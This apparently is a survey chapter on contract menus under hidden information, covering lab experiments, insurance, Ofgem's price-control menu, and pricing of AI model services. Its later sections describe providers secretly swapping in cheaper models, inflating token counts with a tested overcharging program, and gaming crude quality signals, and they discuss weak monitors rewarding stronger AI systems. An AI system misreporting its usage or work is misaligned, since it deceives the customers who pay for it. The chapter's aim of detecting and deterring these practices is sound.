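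Hoppe and Schmitz (2013), in *Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?*, recruited 954 students in Cologne to test one of the simplest menus. A seller with no costs can offer a better good, a worse good or both, and the buyer takes one or neither. Half of the buyers value the better good at 100 and the worse one at 40, while the other half value them at 40 and 30. The seller doesn't know the buyer's type and makes an offer only once.

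In theory, the seller should charge 90 for the better good and 30 for the worse one. High-value buyers then gain 10 from either good, low-value buyers take the worse one, and the seller makes 60 on average. Selling only the better good would bring in 50 at a price of 100, or 40 at a price of 40.

Of the 104 sellers in this version, 74 (71%) offered a menu. In 66 of those menus, the prices gave each type of buyer a reason to choose the good meant for it. Among buyers who received a menu, 28 of the 35 with high values bought the better good and 25 of the 39 with low values bought the worse one, so 72% made the choice the theory predicts. Most of the others were low-value buyers who bought nothing.

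The 71% overstates how many sellers were deliberately sorting their buyers. When Hoppe and Schmitz told sellers the buyer's type, which made a menu pointless, 38% offered one anyway. In another version, low-value buyers valued the better good at 70. A seller's best policy was then to sell it to everyone at that price, but 37% offered a menu. Hidden knowledge therefore roughly doubled the use of menus where the theory recommends them.

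The prices were also well below those predicted, averaging 58 and 23. Sellers who offered a menu made about 32, weighting the two types of buyer equally, and those who offered only the better good made about 27. To find out whether the sellers had miscalculated, Hoppe and Schmitz had another 96 people sell to a computer that always took the most profitable option. About the same share offered a menu (75%), but 46% of the menus now came within two units of the ideal prices. Only one seller had come that close with human buyers. Sellers evidently understood the menu and lowered their prices because they expected people to refuse a lopsided deal.

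In the version where low-value buyers valued the better good at 70, such refusals made the average gain from trade with high-value buyers lower when the seller knew the buyer's type (79) than when the seller didn't (93). The standard theory rules this out. Sellers who knew that the buyer valued the good at 100 often charged more than 70, and some buyers refused to buy.

Experiments with employers had similar results. In one that Antonio Cabrales, Gary Charness and Marie Claire Villeval reported in 2011, principals offered menus to workers of unknown ability. The menus were fairly close to the predicted ones but became more generous over time, and trade was most efficient when workers competed to be hired. Siegenthaler tested a different kind of screening, in which buyers learn about a seller's quality by making a series of offers. Most of the goods were sold, as predicted, but buyers and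 sellers took longer than they should have to reach a deal, which wasted much of the gain from trade.

These were easy problems, with two types and at most a few options. In the Cologne experiment, the better good was worth at most €12 and nobody played twice, so the results are weak evidence about people who have years to study a complicated menu and a lot of money to gain from it.

### Coverage and risk in insurance

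Insurance companies have long offered menus. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, risky customers choose fuller cover than safe ones. *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanié, 2000) turned this prediction into a test that many researchers have since used.

The test for hidden knowledge compares customers who look the same to the insurer. Suppose city drivers have more accidents and also buy more cover because they worry about theft. Drivers with more cover will then tend to have more accidents, but this isn't evidence of hidden knowledge, because the insurer can see where its customers live and charge them accordingly. Chiappori and Salanié therefore used everything the insurer knew to predict how much cover each driver would buy and whether the driver would have an accident. They then checked whether drivers who bought more cover than predicted also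 had more accidents than predicted. In data on about 20,000 young French drivers, they found no such relationship.

A positive correlation would not have proved that drivers knew their own risk, because well-insured drivers may also take less care. Either hidden knowledge or hidden action could produce a positive correlation, so a result of zero is harder to explain than a positive one.

One possible explanation is that new drivers don't yet know how risky they are. Alma Cohen found in 2005 that customers of an Israeli car insurer who chose a low deductible had more accidents, but only if they had been driving for at least three years. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, extended the test to more general conditions and found a positive correlation in French data. *Selection in car insurance when claims are heterogeneous* reports conflicting results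 for different kinds of extra cover in a single Italian dataset.

The evidence from other kinds of insurance is just as varied. Amy Finkelstein and James Poterba found in 2004 that British pensioners who chose annuities with rising payments, which are worth most to people who live long, did live longer. But Hanming Fang, Michael Keane and Dan Silverman found in 2008 that older Americans who bought private insurance to supplement Medicare had lower medical costs than those who didn't. *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Cohen and Siegelman, 2009) reviewed work on several lines of insurance and found that the correlation between coverage and risk exists in some markets and groups of policies but not in others.

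Customers who differ in more than one hidden trait can produce any of these results. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers who look alike. Half have a 20% chance of an accident and half have a 10% chance. Some are also more cautious about money than others, which makes them more likely to buy full cover.

| Customers | Number | Share buying full cover | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky and cautious | 100 | 90% | 90 |
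| Risky and bold | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| Safe and cautious | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Safe and bold | 100 | 10% | 10 |

At each level of caution, risky customers are 30 percentage points more likely to buy full cover, as the theory predicts. But most of the cautious customers are safe drivers, so the insurer ends up with 250 risky buyers and 250 safe ones. The accident rate is therefore 15% both for people with full cover and for people without it. If caution and safety went together more closely, with 450 safe customers and only 50 risky ones being cautious, the buyers would have a lower accident rate (14.5%) than the others (15.5%).

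In 2006, Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found this kind of cancellation in American insurance for long-term care. People with insurance were no more likely than others to enter a nursing home. Yet when a survey asked people how likely they were to enter one within five years, their answers helped predict both who would do so and who had bought insurance, even after allowing for what insurers knew. People who took care of their health and always wore seat belts offset those who expected to need a nursing home, because they bought more insurance and used nursing homes less. In the Medicare study, income, education and cognitive ability helped to explain the reversed correlation, but caution about money didn't seem to.

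Customers may therefore have private information even when the correlation is zero, but an insurer can't then safely infer a customer's risk from the policy the customer chooses. The menus for suppliers avoided this difficulty because the suppliers differed only in unit cost.

### A menu for electricity networks

Regulators have used menus with much more money at stake. Private companies own Britain's local electricity networks, and the energy regulator Ofgem limits what they can charge. The limit depends partly on how much the companies need to invest. They know this better than Ofgem does, and they have a reason to exaggerate it. Ofgem's *Electricity Distribution Price Control Review* (2004) therefore set out a menu for investment between 2005 and 2010.

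Consultants first estimated what each company needed to invest, an amount set to 100 in the figures here. The company's own forecast then determined its spending allowance, its share of any saving or overspend against that allowance, and a fixed payment. A company that forecast 100 got an allowance of 105, a share of 40% and a payment of 2.5. One that forecast 140 got an allowance of 115 and a share of only 20%, and it had to pay 2.4. If both then spent 100, the first would earn 4.5 (40% of 5, plus 2.5) and the second 0.6 (20% of 15, minus 2.4). The table shows nine cells from Ofgem's matrix.

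| Actual spending | Forecast of 100 | Forecast of 120 | Forecast of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 120 | −3.5 | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| 140 | −11.5 | −8.4 | −7.4 |

In each row, the company does best if its forecast matches what it spends. As in the menu for projects with hidden costs and hidden effort, a company that expects low costs takes the stronger incentive to save. Within each column, the reward changes in a straight line with spending, like the bets offered to the energy analyst. A company that is unsure of its costs and cares only about its average reward therefore does best to forecast its average spending.

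The fourteen networks together forecast £5.8 billion, 11% more than the consultants' estimate of £5.2 billion. Western Power Distribution's forecasts matched the estimate, and it received the full 40% share. EDF's three networks asked for 22% more than the estimate and received a 29% share. These figures already include some cuts, because EDF and ScottishPower, the groups with the largest gaps, had asked to take certain items out of their forecasts. Ofgem called this encouraging.

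It is hard to tell whether those companies were revealing their true needs or just moving toward the consultants' figure. *Future use of menus as part of price setting* (2015), by the regulated company Anglian Water, argues that such a menu encourages honesty only if companies forecast once, before they see the regulator's estimate.

Ofgem later renamed the scheme the Information Quality Incentive and extended it from investment to total spending, as Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018) recounts. Ofwat, the water regulator, also used menus. But in Ofgem's price controls that began in 2013, companies kept forecasting more than they spent. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) shows that the forecasts exceeded the costs the companies by then expected by 1% to 23%, depending on the sector and group of companies.

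Those gaps don't measure exaggeration directly, because the scheme also rewarded companies for cutting costs after forecasting them. A company that forecast honestly and then found a cheaper method would look the same as one that had padded its forecast. Ofgem acknowledged that part of the gap could be genuine savings. Ofgem also had no comparison group of companies without a menu.

### Why Ofgem dropped it

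Ofgem proposed in December 2018 to abandon the scheme for gas and electricity transmission and for gas distribution. The consultation version of Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) argues that the scheme's assumptions didn't hold in practice. The most important was that the regulator's estimate must not depend on the company's forecast. Suppose a company needs to spend 100 but forecasts 121, which persuades the regulator to raise its estimate from 100 to 110. The forecast is now only 10% above the estimate. Under the 2004 matrix, the company would get an allowance of about 118, keep 35% of the difference between the allowance and its spending, and receive a small fixed payment. It would earn about 8, compared with 4.5 for an honest forecast.

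Companies may also dislike risk, as the cautious analyst did. If a company is equally likely to spend 100 or 140, a forecast of 120 gives it the best average result, with either a gain of 3.6 or a loss of 8.4. A forecast of 140 narrows the range to a gain of 0.6 or a loss of 7.4. The higher forecast costs the company 1 on average, which a cautious board might accept.

The penalties for exaggerating were small. Under the matrix for gas distribution, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million lost only £0.3 million of a £12.4 million reward. Ofgem also considered the scheme too complicated for companies to explain internally, and had seen no evidence that they paid their managers for accurate forecasts.

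Utility Week (2019) reported that the University of Exeter's Energy Policy Group, which had earlier accused the distribution companies of gaming the scheme with inflated forecasts, welcomed the decision. But SP Energy Networks wanted Ofgem to improve the scheme instead. Frontier Economics, in advice submitted by an association of network companies in New Zealand, cited evidence that the scheme had led British companies to put more effort into their forecasts.

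Some companies replied that the scheme would have worked better if Ofgem had published the details before they submitted their plans. This objection is serious because a menu can't influence a forecast that a company makes before seeing the terms. Ofgem answered that earlier publication would not have made its estimates independent. The terms also weren't entirely stable. Oxera's *Electricity distribution* describes how Britain's competition authority partly upheld a British Gas company's appeal against a change Ofgem had made to the scheme's upfront rewards. The ruling reduced the distribution companies' revenue by about £105 million, or less than 0.4%.

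In the final *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), Ofgem stopped trying to infer a company's costs from its choice on a menu. Instead, the share of savings a company kept would depend on how well Ofgem could estimate its costs from evidence it could check independently. Ofgem provisionally assumed that companies would keep 50% of savings on costs it could estimate with confidence and 15% on the rest, so a company with equal amounts of each would keep 32.5% of all its savings. A company could raise that rate by supplying independent evidence, such as prices from a competitive tender. Ofgem would also charge companies 10% of any poorly justified costs that it removed from the less certain part of their forecasts.

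The gap between what companies request and what Ofgem grants has continued after the menu ended. Oxera (2025) calculates that Ofgem allowed 85% of the basic spending that companies requested for the next set of price controls, compared with 84% in the previous set. A strict regulator could produce such a gap even if the requests were honest, but its persistence suggests that the menu was not the main cause of the disagreement.

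### What better menus would have gained

When regulators haven't offered a menu, economists can estimate what one would have achieved. They build a model of how firms respond to their existing contracts, use cost data to estimate the firms' hidden efficiency and effort, and calculate what the same firms would do under other contracts. Philippe Gagnepain and Marc Ivaldi did this in 2002 for public transport in French cities. Some cities paid the operator a fixed amount in advance, while others covered whatever it cost to run the service.

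Cities that covered all of their operators' costs would have done better with any of the optimal policies that Gagnepain and Ivaldi calculated. Fixed-price contracts did better than the best menu for a city that knew nothing about its operator's efficiency, but worse than the best policy for a fully informed city. Perhaps the cities that used them had learned enough from years of dealing with their operators to set a good price. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how operators respond to incentives, which can be only partly tested with the cost data.

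In 2013, Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort estimated how much would be gained if French cities could commit to their contracts for longer. The gains were significant, but most would have gone to the operators. A city that pays for the service therefore has little reason to pursue such a reform, even if it would increase the two sides' combined benefit.

### Why simple contracts are common

Many large contracts offer no menu. Private construction companies, for example, mostly work for a fixed price or for their costs plus a fee, and the client decides which. Economists have several explanations, and not all of them imply that the client is making a mistake.

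The extra gain from a menu may be too small to matter. In the earlier example of a project with hidden costs, switching from reimbursing every cost to a single fixed price saves the buyer two thirds of what switching to the best menu would save. William Rogerson showed in 2003 that a menu with two options, a fixed price and full reimbursement, achieves at least three quarters of the gain from the best menu when costs are evenly spread and the effort of cutting them rises in a particular way. The cost of drafting a longer menu could easily use up most of the remaining gain, and Corrao and colleagues found that drafting costs are enough to keep menus short.

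Buyers may also know too little to design a good menu. The best terms depend on how common each type of agent is, and a buyer that hires one contractor every ten years has little basis for estimating this. Carroll's results suggest that such a buyer could sensibly offer a simple share of the output, although the principal in his model is unsure what the agent can do, rather than how common each known type is.

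Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis argued in 2001 that hidden costs, which a menu handles well, are often a smaller problem than design changes. In construction, the client and the builder may both discover after signing that the design has to change. A fixed price gives the builder a strong reason to save but makes each change expensive to negotiate, while reimbursing costs weakens that reason but makes changes easier to agree on. The client therefore chooses a contract according to how complicated the project is.

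Even when hidden costs matter, the ratchet effect can rule out a menu if the contractor expects to work for the same client again. When several contractors compete, the client can hold an auction, which reduces the winner's information rent without the client having to design a menu.

These explanations fit the places where menus *are* common. Phone companies, insurers and airlines offer the same few options to millions of customers, so designing the menu costs little per sale, and they can estimate from past sales roughly how many customers of each type to expect. A customer who picks the expensive option also has little to fear from what that choice reveals, because the company has published its prices and other customers pay them too. A city with one bus operator has none of these advantages, and Ofgem, with fourteen networks in a few ownership groups, had only some of them.

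## Buying AI services from a provider that knows more

Most businesses use large language models over the internet. A provider runs the model on its own computers and usually charges by the *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. The customer is the principal and the provider is the agent, although the provider normally sets the price.

The provider has some hidden knowledge before anyone signs, mainly about what its tokens cost to produce. The rest of the customer's problem is hidden action. After signing, the provider decides which model answers each request, how long the model works on it and how many tokens to bill, while the customer sees only the answer and the total charge.

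### What payment by the token rewards

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens for its best model, which costs $4 per million to run. If it secretly sends a request to a smaller model that costs $1 per million, its profit rises from $6 to $9 per million tokens. A customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the provider switched models or the best model did badly that time.

Auditing offers limited help. In 2025, Cai and colleagues examined many ways to detect model substitution and concluded that it is hard to do from the responses alone, according to *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026). They suggested that providers release statistical data or let special hardware verify which model ran. None of this shows that providers cheat. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues), an earlier version of *Adaptive Contracts*,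 noted that nobody had officially acknowledged such misreporting.

A provider can also run the right model but overstate the number of tokens. Most text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. The customer gets the same word and cannot check the count. Competition can make this worse. If an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, a rival can advertise $8, report 25% more tokens and earn the same amount per answer while attracting more customers.

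One remedy is to make the provider disclose the probabilities from which the model drew each token, so that the customer can challenge an implausible split of the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest plausible split is computationally intractable in general, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. They wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens and reports the result only if it passes the plausibility check. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts. With a small Llama model, it inflated the bill by up to 11.2% when the model drew each token from the smallest set of candidates with a combined probability of at least 99%. The figure fell to 1.8% with a cutoff of 95% and to 0.28% with a cutoff of 90%. These results come from a setting that makes word choice unusually varied, as in creative writing. The extra revenue could exceed the cost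 of running the check.

The other remedy is to charge by character instead of by token. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that, among schemes that price an answer as the sum of its tokens' prices, only those based on characters remove the provider's incentive to misreport how it split the text into tokens. At four characters per token, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters, and "Damascus" costs the same however the provider splits it. The provider's profit then varies from one answer to the next, because its costs still depend on tokens and some text needs more tokens per character.

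Paying by the character deals with only one hidden action. The provider can still run a smaller model and keep all the savings. Many models also write long passages of hidden reasoning before they answer, and the customer cannot count characters it never sees.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, compare two ways to bill for reasoning. Suppose extra reasoning costs the provider 2 cents and makes the answer worth 5 cents more to the customer on a hard question, but only 1 cent more on an easy one. A provider that meters reasoning and can bill 3 cents for the extra amount will do it on both questions, while one that charges a fixed price per answer will do it on neither. Feng and Stiller conclude that metering is better for the provider and customer combined when the extra reasoning it encourages is worth more than it costs, and that a fixed price is better otherwise.

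### Paying for evaluated quality

The standard answer to hidden action is to pay for results. But to set the payment, the customer needs to know what the better model costs to run, which is hidden knowledge. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) designed contracts for a customer who knows only an upper limit on how much more the better model costs to run.

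Suppose a hospital buys summaries of medical notes and has an automatic evaluator rate each one. The hospital knows from past data how often each of the provider's two models earns each rating. The small model costs almost nothing to run. The large one costs at most 3 cents more per summary, but only the provider knows the exact figure. The table shows two contracts that make the large model worth running for the provider.

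| Rating | Small model | Large model | Payment, contract A | Payment, contract B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 40% | 50% | 10 cents | 0 |
| Excellent | 10% | 30% | 10 cents | 15 cents |

Under contract A, the provider receives 8 cents on average if it runs the large model and 5 cents if it runs the small one. Under contract B, it receives 4.5 cents or 1.5 cents. The difference is 3 cents in both cases, which covers the extra cost of the large model even if that cost is at its upper limit.

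Each contract is also a statistical test of the null hypothesis that the small model wrote the summary, and the hospital pays when the test rejects it. Let FP be the chance of paying for the small model's work (a false positive), TP the chance of paying for the large model's work (a true positive), and *b* the upper limit on the difference in cost between the two models. A payment of *t* makes the large model worth running if *t*(TP − FP) is at least *b*, so the hospital must pay at least *b*/(TP − FP).

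A hospital that wants the smallest possible maximum payment therefore needs the test with the largest gap between TP and FP. This test also has the smallest sum of error rates, since the chance of missing the large model's work is 1 − TP. Contract A uses this test, with error rates of 50% and 20%, so the payment is 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 cents. A hospital that wants the smallest average payment, *t* × TP, should instead use the test with the lowest ratio FP/TP. Contract B uses that test, with a ratio of one third, so the average payment is 3/(1 − 1/3) = 4.5 cents.

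Saig and colleagues proved that this correspondence holds for any number of models and ratings. When there are several cheaper models, the hospital needs the test that does best against whichever is hardest to tell apart from the large one. Rewards here have to be large enough to pay for good work, unlike in the drug contracts discussed earlier, where they had to be small enough to keep useless products out.

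The contract handles the hidden cost without revealing it. If the large model costs only 2 cents more, the hospital pays 4.5 cents on average when it could have paid 3 had it known, and the provider keeps the difference. If the large model costs 4 cents more, the provider runs the small one. So the contract is a hedge rather than a menu, and it depends on a good guess about the limit.

Saig and colleagues estimated the price of this hedge for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models, using rough figures for electricity. On two sets of programming problems, not knowing the costs raised the payment by about 15%. The contract for the easier set was more expensive because the models' pass rates on it were closer together. In a conversation test where GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10, the lowest average payment rose from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens. Contracts with the smallest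 maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a basic amount for most, and extra for the best. The models are old, and benchmark questions are narrower than what customers ask.

Later work adds another hidden action, the number of tokens the provider lets the model use. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, assume the provider is a specialist using publicly available models, so everyone knows the costs. The customer pays a share of the value of correct answers. In one example, the provider chooses between two small Llama models for mathematics problems, and the larger costs four times as much per token.

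By Sreenivas and Larson's estimates, a customer who settles for the smaller model should offer the agent a 14% share, and keeps value equal to 37 percentage points of accuracy. The agent switches to the larger model only at a share of about 37%, but the customer then keeps more, 45 points. If the customer could require the larger model, the best share would be 23%, even with the token budget still hidden, and the customer would keep 49 points. When Sreenivas and Larson had learning programs play the agent, the programs usually switched models within 10 to 15% of the predicted share.

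### Inspecting only some of the answers

Evaluating an answer also costs money, sometimes more than the answer itself. The contracts in Saig, Garbuz and colleagues' 2026 paper let the customer look at a cheap signal first and pay for a closer inspection only when that signal makes it worthwhile. The customer announces in advance which signals will lead to an inspection and what it will pay in each case. These contracts are also mainly meant to control a hidden action, the provider's choice of model.

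Their first experiment used 805 general prompts and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The cheap signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The inspection, which cost 30 cents, was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that won was worth $2 to the customer.

Under the best contract, the customer pays 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it. The customer inspects short answers, and pays 47 cents for each one that wins and nothing for each one that loses. The table gives the average result per answer in cents, calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

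| Model | Value to customer | Cost to provider | Payment | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | 0.03 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 88 | 0.03 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 108 | 0.47 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The provider therefore runs GPT-4o. Only 11% of that model's answers are short, so inspections cost the customer an average of 3.3 cents per answer instead of 30. The customer keeps about $1.00, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt to the signal. When Saig, Garbuz and colleagues redrew the prompts at random, the adaptive contract was better about 90% of the time and never worse, because a customer can always choose to inspect everything or nothing.

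Selective inspection benefits both sides in this experiment. Without it, GPT-4o isn't worth paying for, and the provider can earn little from the cheaper models. With it, the customer buys the better model and the provider earns a rent of more than 4 cents per answer. However, the provider loses when the customer would have bought the expensive model anyway and a cheap inspection clearly shows which model ran. The payment then falls towards the provider's cost.

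The provider's loss appeared in a second experiment, in which six OpenAI models fixed software bugs at different rates. The customer always wanted GPT-5, the best of them, which fixed 65% of the bugs. GPT-5 mini cost about an eighth as much and fixed 60%, so a few tests could hardly distinguish the two. The customer first ran two tests and could then pay for more. When further tests were cheap, it was best to run them after two successes. At a higher price it was best to run them after two failures, and at a still higher price not to run them at all. The provider's profit generally fell as the second round of tests grew larger and more informative.

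The length rule in the first experiment would be easy to exploit, because a short answer from GPT-4o earns the provider 22 cents on average and a long one only 3 cents. If the provider could shorten every answer without losing more comparisons, the customer would spend about 52 cents per answer on payments and inspections instead of 8. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues acknowledge that providers may game crude measures like length, and consider unit tests for software much harder to game.

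A customer can save more by inspecting at random. Instead of inspecting every short answer and paying 47 cents for a win, it could inspect one in ten and pay $4.70, which gives the provider the same incentive on average at a tenth of the inspection cost. But inspecting one in a thousand and paying $470 is cheaper still, so there is no best contract, because the customer can always save more by inspecting less often and paying more per win. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues consider two restrictions that solve this problem. In one, the customer can't commit to how often it inspects. In the other, an inspection can only reduce the payment. In a small numerical example, random inspection under these restrictions lowered the customer's total cost from 6.6 to between 6.3 and 6.4.

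### Using competition to find the cost

A customer with several possible providers can make them bid. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) describes two providers whose answers are equally good. The first charges 6 cents per token and has a cost of 1 cent, while the second charges 7 cents and has a cost of 4 cents. If they competed for the work, the price could fall to 4 cents, where the second provider drops out.

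The proposed platform runs an auction for every query. It grades the answers and excludes providers whose quality is clearly below the customer's standard. It generally gives the query to the lowest bidder at the price of the next-lowest bid, though it favors providers it has tried less often. A provider's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives. If it bids above its estimated cost, it risks losing profitable work, and if it bids below, it risks winning work at a loss. The auction therefore gives the provider a reason to reveal what it privately knows about its costs, while the grading limits what it can gain by quietly using a worse model.

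The winner keeps the difference between its own cost and the runner-up's, so customers save money only when that difference is small. In simulations with Llama and Qwen models, customers paid 12% less than the winner's list price on graduate-level science questions, where two qualified providers had similar costs. On school mathematics problems, where the winner was much cheaper than its rivals, they paid 37% more. These figures leave out the rounds in which the platform paid extra to try providers. With those rounds included, customers paid 10% less on the science questions and 51% more on the mathematics problems.

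Rontogiannis and colleagues had no data on real costs, so they assumed that list prices were 25% above cost. The platform also needs many similar queries that it can grade automatically. In the simulations, the best provider became the most frequently chosen after 10,000 to 30,000 queries. Providers might also collude, since each one's payment depends on the others' bids.

### When the provider designs the menu

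Contracts that pay by quality require a customer with enough bargaining power to propose them, such as a large healthcare company. Most customers instead choose from the provider's plans. In that case the customers have the hidden knowledge, because the provider can't see how much they need the model or what they need it for. The provider then faces the problem of a monopolist who sells different qualities to customers with different tastes.

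Suppose a million tokens cost a provider $1. Half of its customers are light users, who value *q* million tokens a month at 5*q* − *q*²/2 dollars, and half are heavy users, who value them at 7*q* − *q*²/2. If the provider could tell them apart, it would sell 4 million tokens to each light user and 6 million to each heavy one. Because it can't, its best menu offers 2 million tokens for $8 or 6 million for $20. A heavy user gains $4 from either plan and takes the larger one, while a light user breaks even on the smaller one. The provider makes an average of $10 per customer, compared with $9 from the best single plan, which sells 6 million tokens for $24 to heavy users only.

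Like the buyer who ordered less from the expensive supplier, the provider cuts the smaller plan from 4 million tokens to 2 million so that it can charge heavy users more. Usage limits on cheap plans can therefore be profitable even when the provider has computing power to spare.

Customers differ in more than one way. A law firm might need a few long, accurate documents, while a shop might need thousands of short replies. As an earlier section explained, customers usually can't be ranked when they have several hidden traits. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2026), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, give conditions under which customers can still be ranked. If tokens turn into results in the same way for every task, a single number captures everything about a customer that matters for the menu, even though the customer places a different value on each task.

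The best menu then consists of budgets. The customer pays for a plan and spends the plan's budget on any mix of token classes, each priced at the provider's cost. The provider makes its profit on the plan, so it has no need to distort the customer's choice among tokens. In the example, the smaller plan would contain $2 of tokens at cost and the larger one $6. An earlier version of the work, *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), described the menu as fixed fees combined with per-token prices, and also predicted tiers for customers who want a model adapted to their own data.

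Bergemann and colleagues find counterparts to each part of the theory in the pricing of Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. They list menus of token budgets, plans with a maximum or minimum spend, several versions of a model, and flat prices per token for customers whose software calls the model directly. When Saig, Garbuz and colleagues recorded OpenAI's prices for their experiment, the company offered the last two, charging $0.60 per million tokens for GPT-4o Mini and $10 for GPT-4o.

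That is a fairly weak test, because other theories predict similar price lists. A flat price per token would also make sense if costs rose in proportion to tokens. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) derives flat prices from a model in which customers differ in willingness to pay, amount of work and impatience. Offering faster and slower hardware sorts customers by impatience, and within each speed the best price per task doesn't depend on volume. In the paper's calculations for two kinds of Nvidia chips, offering two speeds earned 26% to 66% more profit than offering one. Bergemann and colleagues' most distinctive prediction is that tokens within a plan sell at cost, but outsiders can't easily check this because they can't see the provider's cost either.

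Some services also let customers decide how much reasoning to buy. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. The customer can accept the default, change it or decline the service. The default affects how much reasoning customers get only if they value the convenience of keeping it. Otherwise, everyone who uses the service gets the amount that suits them best at that price. Customers who set the amount themselves still have to trust the provider's count of the hidden reasoning tokens.

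## Delegating to an AI system that knows more than its user

The agent in the last section was a company that wanted money, but the agent can also be the AI system itself. The menu of 9 units for 16 or 7 units for 14 worked because of four assumptions that are doubtful for an AI system: the supplier wanted the same thing whenever the buyer asked, it cared about the payment, it trusted the buyer to pay, and the buyer knew what the supplier could do.

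### Whether AI systems have stable preferences

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices. If a person's choices are consistent enough, an economist can give each option a number so that the person always picks the option with the highest number. Bergemann and colleagues suggest treating AI systems the same way, with "preferences" as shorthand for coherent behavior. They point out that an auctioneer can raise revenue without understanding how bidders' brains produce their choices. They also expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more coherent.

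*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends a similar view, defining beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as rankings of how things could be. Critics object that a system's outputs may not reflect any stable internal state. The reply is that such states would help a system predict text and solve problems, so whether it has them is largely an empirical question.

Some of the evidence supports the comparison with people. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them do the one they chose. The models were more likely to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. More capable models had stronger preferences and less often made circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences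 Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries, then fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking.

But a ranking that holds under one set of prompts may fail under another. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that most models favored equal splits in games about dividing money, but kept more for themselves when the social context was hidden. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, several models often chose an option because of its position in the prompt, which the analysis had to correct for. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that when models put dollar values on items for a user, no single set of values fit their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)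 concludes that tests of this kind describe one trained system and don't show that it has a stable utility function.

Unstable preferences are a problem for menus because the principal infers the agent's type from its choice. If a system picks the cautious option 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under another, its choice is weak evidence of its type. A user could keep the wording fixed, but a system that reads emails and web pages as it works would still encounter new text that could change its behavior.

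### What an AI system might accept as payment

Developers already train AI systems with rewards, which are numbers that make some behavior more likely. Bergemann and colleagues note that these rewards need not cost money and have no upper limit. In their theory, a designer can therefore cancel out whatever a system would gain by misbehaving. If several systems hold different beliefs about one another, the designer can also get any result they want by scoring each system's predictions about the others. In another application, a weak monitor chooses the rewards for a stronger system from a list the designer provides. With the right list, the stronger system does what the human wants, even if the designer knows neither system's bias.

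These results depend on the systems valuing the rewards as the model assumes. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that training leaves systems with preferences that are hard to determine. A system trained with one reward may end up pursuing something else, and promising it more reward might then have no effect.

A user could instead offer a system something it seems to prefer. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with writing and translation tasks. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which compared 8,400 pairs of results. Leaving out ties, they preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

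The models could have done better work. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse, so the models weren't ignoring the prize altogether. But they may not have believed that the sponsor existed, and none of the prizes would have benefited them. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that another offer would work.

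*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) compared incentives written into a prompt with changes in the resources a system receives. In 240 trials with two models, the wording had no detectable effect on success. Giving systems more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, but at 4.8 times the cost. This lowered success per dollar, since a 4.8-fold increase in cost can raise success per dollar only if the original success rate is below 1/4.8, or 21%. The result also isn't evidence that models value resources, because more computing power makes a system more capable whatever its goals.

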